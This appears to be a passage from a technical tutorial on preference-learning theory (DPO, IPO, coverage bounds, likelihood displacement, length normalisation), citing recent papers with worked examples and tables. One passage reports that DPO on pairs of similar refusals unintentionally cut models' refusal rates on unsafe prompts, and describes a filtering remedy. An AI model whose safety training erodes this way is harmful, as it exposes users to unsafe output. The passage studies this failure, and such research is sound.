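Random transitions also weaken the coverage that a reference policy provides. When a response has a fixed maximum length and its text alone determines the next state, the best policy makes no response more than exp(R/β) times as likely as the reference does. With random transitions, this ratio can be unbounded. Liu proves that an event with probability p under the best policy still has probability at least

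exp(−2.75·H/β) · p^(1 + 6H/β)

under the reference. At β = 6H, an event with p = 0.1 has a guaranteed reference probability of only 0.006. With deterministic transitions and H steps, the figure would be 0.085. This is enough to learn from reference data without assuming coverage, but at β = 6H the number of samples in the bound grows as 1/ε² again.

### When plugging in the estimates fails

The simplest method estimates each reward and transition by its average in the data, then uses the best policy for those estimates. Liu shows that this plug-in method can fail at small β even when the data cover the best policy well.

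A one-step version shows why. Half the time, the reference policy gives a main response that succeeds 75% of the time. Otherwise, it picks one of n rare responses that each succeed 50% of the time, where n is also the number of records. Each rare response then appears in the records 0.5 times on average, and about 15% of them appear exactly once and succeed. The plug-in method assigns a reward of 1 to these responses and 0 to those that never appear. At β = 0.1, its policy gives a rare response 68% of the time and succeeds 58% of the time, compared with 62.5% for the reference policy and 73% for the best policy.

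In the theorem, the number of rare actions also grows with the dataset, so more data does not solve the problem. The loss stays above 9% of the reward range when β is below roughly 1/35 of that range, and the limit on β is stricter for large datasets. The example suggests that larger values of β can cause problems too. A pessimistic method avoids the problem because the margin for an action seen once is large enough to cancel a lucky success. But in one of Liu's simulations, where the data covered the important steps well, the plug-in method lost less than both pessimistic versions.

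### Coverage can outweigh the better rate

Suppose one response has reward 1 and reference probability exp(−1/β), and all others have reward 0. When β is small, the best policy gives the good response about half the time, although it is very rare in the data. To make learning easier, suppose we also know that the other responses are equally good, so we only have to estimate one reward difference. The table shows how many comparisons of reference responses are needed to bring the expected loss on the penalised objective down to 0.01.

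| β | Reference probability of the good response | Its density ratio under the best policy | Comparisons for ε = 0.01 | Saving from the 1/ε rate (β/ε) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.37 | 1.7 | 130 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 4.0 | 540 | 50 |
| 0.2 | 0.0067 | 74 | 24,000 | 20 |
| 0.1 | 0.000045 | 11,000 | 7.0 million | 10 |
| 0.05 | 2 × 10⁻⁹ | 240 million | 310 billion | 5 |

The last column is 1/ε² divided by 1/(β·ε), the factor by which the faster rate reduces the number of comparisons needed if coverage stays the same. As β falls from 1 to 0.1, this factor falls from 100 to 10, while the density ratio grows from 1.7 to 11,000. At β = 0.1, the good response appears in one of every 11,000 pairs.

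We chose the reference probability to make the problem hard. If the good response were much rarer, the best policy would rarely produce it, and missing it would make little difference. If it were more common, the data would cover it better. In a real dataset, we don't know which case applies.

### Comparisons from the improving policy

Now suppose people compare responses from the current policy instead of the reference. In the example at β = 0.1, once the policy gives the good response half the time, half of all pairs compare it with another response. About 1,300 such comparisons would reduce the loss to 0.01, instead of 7 million from the reference. The good response first has to turn up, which takes about 11,000 pairs on average.

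*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (January 2026) formalises this idea as a theorem about DPO. The theorem assumes Bradley–Terry choices and policies whose log density ratios are linear in known features, apart from the normaliser. After each round, the policy is closer to π⋆ and its responses cover π⋆ better, so the next batch is more informative.

Let κ be the KL divergence from π⋆ that we accept, W the coverage coefficient in terms of the features, and L a limit on the size of the policy's parameters. Leaving out constants and the number of features, the requirements are:

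- for comparisons of reference responses only, at least W/κ;
- for fresh comparisons in each round, about L²/κ or W·log(L/√κ), whichever is larger.

With W = 22,000, L = 10 and κ = 0.001, the offline requirement is 22 million comparisons. The two terms for fresh comparisons are 100,000 and about 127,000. Poor coverage still makes the early batches large, but it no longer multiplies the number of comparisons needed for high accuracy.

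The theorem assumes that the fresh labels follow the true preferences. If a language model supplies them, the policy converges to that model's preferences instead. The same paper also gives a method that chooses a fixed set of informative offline responses before training and mixes them with samples from the current policy. This removes the dependence on coverage and needs only two rounds, but choosing the responses requires known features and a separate calculation for every prompt.

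### What this means for a large network

None of these bounds gives a usable number for a large language model. For a linear reward function, log N is roughly proportional to the number of parameters. If the same held for a network with 8 billion parameters, log N would be in the billions, while the summarisation dataset used by Song and colleagues has 92,900 comparisons. The bounds for finite tables are even less useful, because they grow with the number of possible responses. Liu reports that even in small simulations, the upper bound on the loss was larger than the loss from returning the reference policy unchanged.

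The pessimistic methods are also hard to run because their margins depend on the largest disagreement between any two reward functions in the class. Nobody can compute this exactly for a large network, although heuristic approximations exist. The theorems also assume that the learner returns the exact reweighted policy for its estimated rewards. A trained network only approximates that policy, and more comparisons don't remove this error.

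The theorems are more useful for deciding how to spend a labelling budget. If good responses are rare under the reference, improving the reference or labelling new responses from the current policy should help more than labelling many more pairs sampled from the same reference. Raising β also lowers the number of comparisons in the bounds, but it does so by moving the target policy closer to the reference, which may lower its reward.

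The number of prompts the comparisons come from also matters. In *Pointwise or Pairwise*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) study datasets with several scored responses per prompt and judge policies by plain reward. When the learner chooses from a finite set of reward functions, their bounds contain a term that shrinks only as the number of prompts grows, even if the learner uses score differences. Ten thousand pairs from 100 prompts may therefore teach a model less about new prompts than the same number from 10,000 prompts.

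## Why do estimated ratios drift or explode during training?

Estimated density ratios can drift or explode during training for three reasons. First, when all the labels on a pair agree, the DPO loss keeps falling as the gap between the two responses' log ratios grows without limit. Second, the loss depends only on that gap, so both responses can lose probability while the loss falls. Third, a response's log ratio is a sum over its tokens, so tiny changes per token can produce very large ratios in long text.

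### When every label agrees

As we saw earlier, if a share p of people prefer the first response in a pair, the DPO loss is lowest when σ(m) = p. The margin m is β times the gap between the two log density ratios, so the best gap is

log(p/(1 − p)) / β,

which goes to infinity as p approaches 1. At p = 1 the expected loss is log(1 + e^(−m)), which gets closer to zero as m grows but never reaches a minimum. A larger β doesn't help, because infinity divided by any β is still infinite. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, conclude that the KL penalty gets weaker as preferences become more certain.

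People rarely agree completely, but most datasets have only one label per pair, so the labels for each pair are always unanimous. Even if three people judged A and B in the running example, all three would agree 41% of the time.

Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, prove that if no response appears in more than one preference pair, every minimum of the DPO loss has infinite log-ratio gaps between preferred and rejected responses. This holds for any β, and a larger β only slows training down. If each response has its own logit (the score that softmax turns into a probability), training with small gradient steps takes about 81 times as long to reach a gap of 10 at β = 1 as at β = 0.1, and the gap keeps growing afterward. A policy reaches the minimum if it gives every rejected response zero probability and every preferred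 one a positive probability, even if it almost always produces responses that appear in no pair.

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues suggest that a separate reward model offers some protection, because practitioners regularise it and its rewards stay finite.

### A finite target

Identity preference optimization (IPO) replaces the reward with the probability that a response beats one drawn from the data distribution. This probability lies between 0 and 1, so the ideal policy's density ratio to the reference policy can't exceed exp(1/β).

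To learn this policy from single comparisons, IPO uses each record twice. Let g be the gap between the preferred and rejected responses' log ratios. The target for g is 1/β in the recorded order and 0 in the reversed order, and the average squared error is

½[(g − 1/β)² + g²] = (g − 1/(2β))² + 1/(4β²).

The last term is constant, so training on each record moves the gap towards 1/(2β). For a single pair where a share p of people prefer the first response, the gap that minimizes the expected loss is (2p − 1)/(2β). The table compares the two losses at β = 0.1.

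| Share preferring the first response | Best log-ratio gap, DPO | Best log-ratio gap, IPO |
|---|---|---|
| 73.1% | 10 | 2.3 |
| 90% | 22 | 4.0 |
| 99% | 46 | 4.9 |
| 100% | infinite | 5.0 |

When two responses are equally likely and everyone prefers the same one, IPO's policy chooses the preferred response 62% of the time at β = 1 and 99.3% at β = 0.1, while DPO's policy always chooses it at both values. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues also trained small policies on three actions, using one comparison per pair, all consistent with each other. DPO learned to always choose the action that won both its comparisons at every β they tried, whereas IPO stayed near the reference policy when β was large.

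The same β has different effects in DPO and IPO, so comparing them at equal β is misleading. In the running example, IPO's target at β = 0.2 gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.199, 0.486 and 0.315, close to those of the best policy under the usual objective at β = 1.

A finite gap can also be too small to reverse the reference policy's ranking, as *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) points out. If the reference makes the rejected response e^20 times as likely as the preferred one, a gap of 5 still leaves the rejected response e^15 times as likely.

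### When both probabilities fall

IPO fixes the size of the gap, but like DPO it doesn't constrain how high or low the two probabilities are. As we saw earlier, a policy can cut A's probability from 0.5 to 0.03 and B's from 0.4 to 0.07, give the rest to C, and still fit comparisons of A and B perfectly.

*On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) shows this happening in an extreme run with GPT-2 Medium, a 2019 model, trained on 100 pairs for 1,000 epochs. The average log probability fell from −247 to −308 for preferred responses and from −259 to −437 for rejected ones. The gap between them grew from 12 to 129, even though a typical preferred response had become about 10^26 times less likely.

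Because the two responses in a pair share parameters in a network, a gradient step that lowers the dispreferred response's probability can also lower the preferred response's. If every response had its own logit, the step would always raise the preferred response's probability.

In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this fall in the preferred response's probability "likelihood displacement". To study where the lost probability goes, they trained models on a single prompt with one-token answers. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most.

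We can reproduce this with one number per token. A model computes a token's logit by multiplying a vector for the token by a vector for the context. Suppose the token vectors are −1 for "No", −1.5 for "Never" and +1 for "Yes". Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" moves the context number in the direction of "No" minus "Never", which is +0.5. A unit step then changes the logits by −0.5 for "No", −0.75 for "Never" and +0.5 for "Yes". The logit for "No" rises relative to "Never", as intended, but the logit for "Yes" rises relative to both.

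The same thing can undo safety training. Razin and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, using pairs of its own responses. In over 70% of the pairs, both responses were refusals. Llama's refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma-2B-IT's fell from 80.5% to 54.8%.

Their remedy is to remove pairs whose two responses the model represents too similarly. They score each pair by summing the model's internal vectors over each response, taking the inner product of the two sums, and subtracting the squared length of the preferred response's sum. Training on pairs with higher scores led to larger falls in the preferred response's probability, while edit distance didn't predict these falls. Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores prevented the drop in refusals and raised the refusal rate more than adding a supervised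 loss did. That leaves very little data, though, and the drop returned when they kept much more than 15%.

A supervised loss on the preferred responses is easier to apply. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) combined it with a length-normalised DPO loss, and the implicit reward of the preferred responses stayed within 0.08 of zero while that of the rejected responses fell to −14.2. But in *ECHO* (2026), such a loss didn't prevent a related failure in which the model's vocabulary collapses.

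*Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (Im, Danieli and colleagues, 2026) instead penalises changes in the pair's total probability, calculated from the geometric mean of each response's token probabilities. This doesn't strictly conserve probability. If the mean falls from 0.50 to 0.49 over 500 tokens, the penalty barely changes, but the response becomes about 24,000 times less likely. The method still reduced displacement on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and achieved relative gains of more than 20% on AlpacaEval 2 and 9% on general benchmarks. It also normalises the DPO loss by length, which may explain part of the gain.

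Measurements of token log ratios suggest why DPO can improve a model while making preferred responses less likely. Under DPO, most token log ratios lay between −2.5 and 2.5, but the lowest one in a response was typically around −10. A single token at −10 makes the whole response about 22,000 times less likely than under the reference policy, even if the model has barely changed elsewhere. Any particular long response also has a negligible probability to begin with, so making it even less likely does no harm unless similar good responses become less likely too.

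### Where the penalty function is lowest

In *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (February 2026), Pipano, Sabach and colleagues trace the fall in probability to the penalty. They prove that the DPO loss also follows from a weaker objective. This objective penalises only the responses in the dataset, so probability can move to any other response without penalty.

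Let r̂ be the highest reward among the responses missing from the data, and suppose that no response in the data has a higher one. At the optimum, moving a little probability between the two groups must make no difference, so each response in the data satisfies

r − β·f′(w) = r̂.

Since r is at most r̂, f′(w) can't be positive. If f falls to a single minimum and then rises, w can't exceed the ratio at that minimum. The KL function u·log u has its minimum at 1/e, or 0.368, so every response in the data loses at least 63% of its probability under the reference policy. The chi-squared plus KL function in χPO has its minimum at 0.567. Pipano and colleagues propose SquaredPO, which uses ½(log u)² and has its minimum at 1.

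In the running example, suppose the data compare only A and B, and C isn't penalised. At β = 1 the optimal policies are:

| Penalty | Lowest point of f | Ratio for A | Ratio for B | Probability of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL | 0.368 | 0.050 | 0.135 | 0.921 |
| Chi-squared plus KL | 0.567 | 0.120 | 0.278 | 0.829 |
| Squared logarithm | 1 | 0.426 | 0.567 | 0.560 |

The policy in the KL row has the right odds between A and B, 2.175, so it has the same DPO loss as the fully penalised policy, which gives C a probability of 0.318. SquaredPO reduces the displacement but doesn't prevent it, because the lowest point sets an upper limit on the ratios but no lower limit. Pipano and colleagues acknowledge that their condition is necessary but hasn't been shown to be sufficient. The argument also describes solutions that the loss allows, without showing that gradient descent finds them.

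They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on Reddit summaries at β = 0.01. The table shows win rates (%) against the model before training, as judged by GPT-4.

| Passes through the data | SquaredPO | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.8 ± 0.7 | 51.2 ± 0.8 | 51.8 ± 1.0 |
| 2 | 50.6 ± 1.1 | 48.9 ± 1.1 | 45.0 ± 1.1 |
| 4 | 51.0 ± 0.7 | 48.3 ± 1.1 | 34.7 ± 1.3 |

Among preferred responses that lost probability in the first training pass, 99.6% kept losing it in every later pass under DPO, compared with 4.2% under SquaredPO. In a second test, with Qwen2-0.5B on UltraFeedback, the figures were 35.6% for DPO and 1.6% for SquaredPO. SquaredPO was clearly more stable, but no method did much better than the untrained model, so part of its stability may come from changing the model little.

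SquaredPO's implicit reward, β·log(w)/w, supports that reading. It peaks at w = e with a value of 0.37β, so at β = 0.01, raising the preferred response's ratio can add at most 0.0037 to the margin. Lowering the rejected response's ratio to 0.034 adds 1, whereas DPO needs a log-ratio gap of 100 for the same margin. Beyond w = e, the implicit reward falls as w grows, which reverses the training signal. If a rejected response has become more than e times as likely as under the reference, the loss pushes its probability up further.

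### Suppressing one response and keeping the other

In April 2026, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics*, worked out when a training step lowers the rejected response without lowering the preferred one. Let s_w and s_l be the gradients of the two log probabilities, and let d_w and d_l be the weights that the loss puts on raising the preferred response and lowering the rejected one. For a small gradient step,

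change in log π(y_w) ∝ d_w·‖s_w‖² − d_l·⟨s_w, s_l⟩,

change in log π(y_l) ∝ d_w·⟨s_w, s_l⟩ − d_l·‖s_l‖².

The inner product ⟨s_w, s_l⟩ is usually positive, because the two responses depend on the parameters in similar ways. Write ρ for the cosine of the angle between the gradients and k for ‖s_l‖/‖s_w‖. The first change is not negative and the second not positive when

ρ·k ≤ d_w/d_l ≤ k/ρ.

Chen and colleagues call this range the disentanglement band. Below it both probabilities fall, and above it both rise.

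DPO always has d_w = d_l, so its ratio d_w/d_l is 1. With ρ = 0.8 and gradients of equal length, the band runs from 0.8 to 1.25, and DPO is inside it. If the rejected response's gradient is 1.5 times as long as the chosen one's, the band runs from 1.2 to 1.88 and DPO is below it. With ‖s_w‖ and the weights set to 1, the chosen response's log probability then changes by −0.20 and the rejected response's by −1.05. Longer responses tend to have longer gradients. This fits the data of Razin and colleagues, where the rejected response was often the longer one in the pairs with the highest similarity scores. Their score has the same form as the condition for DPO to lower the chosen response's log probability, ⟨s_w, s_l⟩ > ‖s_w‖², but uses internal vectors in place of gradients.

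Reward calibration addresses this by rescaling the two gradients so that d_w/d_l equals k, the middle of the band on a logarithmic scale. In the example, the changes become +0.24 and −0.37. If people disagree about a pair, DPO's calibrated updates still cancel at the correct preference probability, because swapping the labels also swaps the scaling factors. But the practical version uses running averages over many records, which breaks this symmetry and can shift the solution.

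The next table shows average scores on six knowledge and reasoning benchmarks after training on UltraFeedback. DIL here uses the logistic loss.

| Loss | Mistral 7B, original | Mistral 7B, calibrated | Qwen2.5-7B, original | Qwen2.5-7B, calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 24.3 | 36.4 | 44.8 | 45.3 |
| DDRO | 16.5 | 36.3 | 45.3 | 45.2 |
| SimPO | 36.4 | 36.4 | 45.5 | 45.8 |
| DIL | 36.4 | 36.3 | 43.7 | 45.1 |

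The two large gains came in runs that failed without calibration. Uncalibrated DPO on Mistral scored 22.7% on ARC, a multiple-choice science test where guessing gives about 25%, and uncalibrated DDRO solved none of the GSM8K problems. Across all seven losses tested, the other changes were between −0.05 and +1.33 points. Calibration therefore seems useful for preventing collapse, and adds only about 4% to the training time on Mistral, but it does not seem to reliably improve a run that already works.

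The analysis covers one small step of plain gradient descent on one pair, while the experiments used AdamW, which rescales every parameter's update. It is also sometimes right for the preferred response to become less likely. In the running example, the best policy at β = 0.5 gives B a lower probability than the reference does.

### Long responses

The log ratio of a response is the sum of its tokens' log ratios, so a steady change per token makes the ratio grow or shrink exponentially with length.

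| Average log ratio per token | Ratio after 50 tokens | Ratio after 500 tokens | DPO implicit reward after 500 tokens, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.6 | 148 | 0.5 |
| 0.02 | 2.7 | 22,000 | 1.0 |
| 0.05 | 12 | 72 billion | 2.5 |
| −0.05 | 0.08 | 1.4 × 10⁻¹¹ | −2.5 |

Random variation adds up too, though more slowly. If the token log ratios are independent with mean zero and standard deviation 0.1, their sum over 500 tokens has a standard deviation of 2.2, so sequence ratios of 9 and 1/9 are ordinary.

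Losses that use the ratio's logarithm can handle these numbers, but losses that use the ratio itself often can't. This problem caused DDRO's gradient spikes, and Pipano and colleagues had to cap SquaredPO's factor of 1/w at e^50.

Length can also distort what DPO learns. Suppose the preferred response has 100 tokens and the rejected one has 500. Lowering every token's log probability by 0.01 changes the two log ratios by −1 and −5, so the gap between them grows by 4, even though the change has nothing to do with quality and makes both responses less likely. If the lengths were swapped, raising every token's log probability by 0.01 would also increase the gap by 4.

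**Length normalisation** divides each log ratio by the number of tokens, |y|. *Limite 1B* (2026), a technical report on a small language model, uses this version of DPO with β = 5. In the example above, the shift would then leave the gap unchanged. But the optimal policy changes as well. Setting the normalised implicit reward equal to the true reward, up to a constant λ(x) for each prompt, gives

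π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(|y|·(r(x,y) − λ(x))/β).

The reward now counts once per token, so the penalty is weaker for longer responses. If all responses have n tokens, the best policy is the usual one with β/n in place of β. At β = 5, a one-point difference in reward corresponds to a log-ratio gap of 10 between two 50-token responses and 100 between two 500-token responses. Normalisation therefore removes a bias in the comparison but does not limit the ratio of a whole response.

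Experiments on normalisation have given mixed results. In *SimPO* (2024), which has no reference policy, removing normalisation did more harm than any other change tested, and the model came to favour longer text. *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* (2026), which keeps the reference policy, found that adding normalisation significantly lowered scores on two of its benchmarks. It notes that normalising effectively reduces β, so a fair comparison requires retuning β.

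The effect of **clipping** depends on what we clip. χPO clips the margin, so a pair with a unanimous label has no gradient once its margin reaches 2R, twice the reward range. This makes the target finite, but a pair with a margin below −2R has no gradient either, so the worst mistakes go uncorrected. Clipping density ratios causes the bias we saw with DRPO, and it affects long responses after very small changes in token probabilities. A cap of 2.5 on the ratio of a 500-token response takes effect when its tokens become just 0.18% more probable on average.

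**Bounded losses** limit how much one record can matter, which helps with mislabelled pairs. For comparisons, though, a bound on the loss itself can make the first problem worse. Take the loss 1 − σ(m), which never exceeds 1. If a share p of people prefer the first response, its expected value is

p·(1 − σ(m)) + (1 − p)·σ(m) = p + (1 − 2p)·σ(m).

For any p above ½, this is lowest at an infinite margin, so a 51% majority leads to the same policy as a unanimous vote. DPO's loss has no upper bound, but its gradient weight never exceeds β, and the loss still has the correct finite target whenever the data contain both labels. RDRO bounds both the gradient weights and the target ratio, regardless of length.
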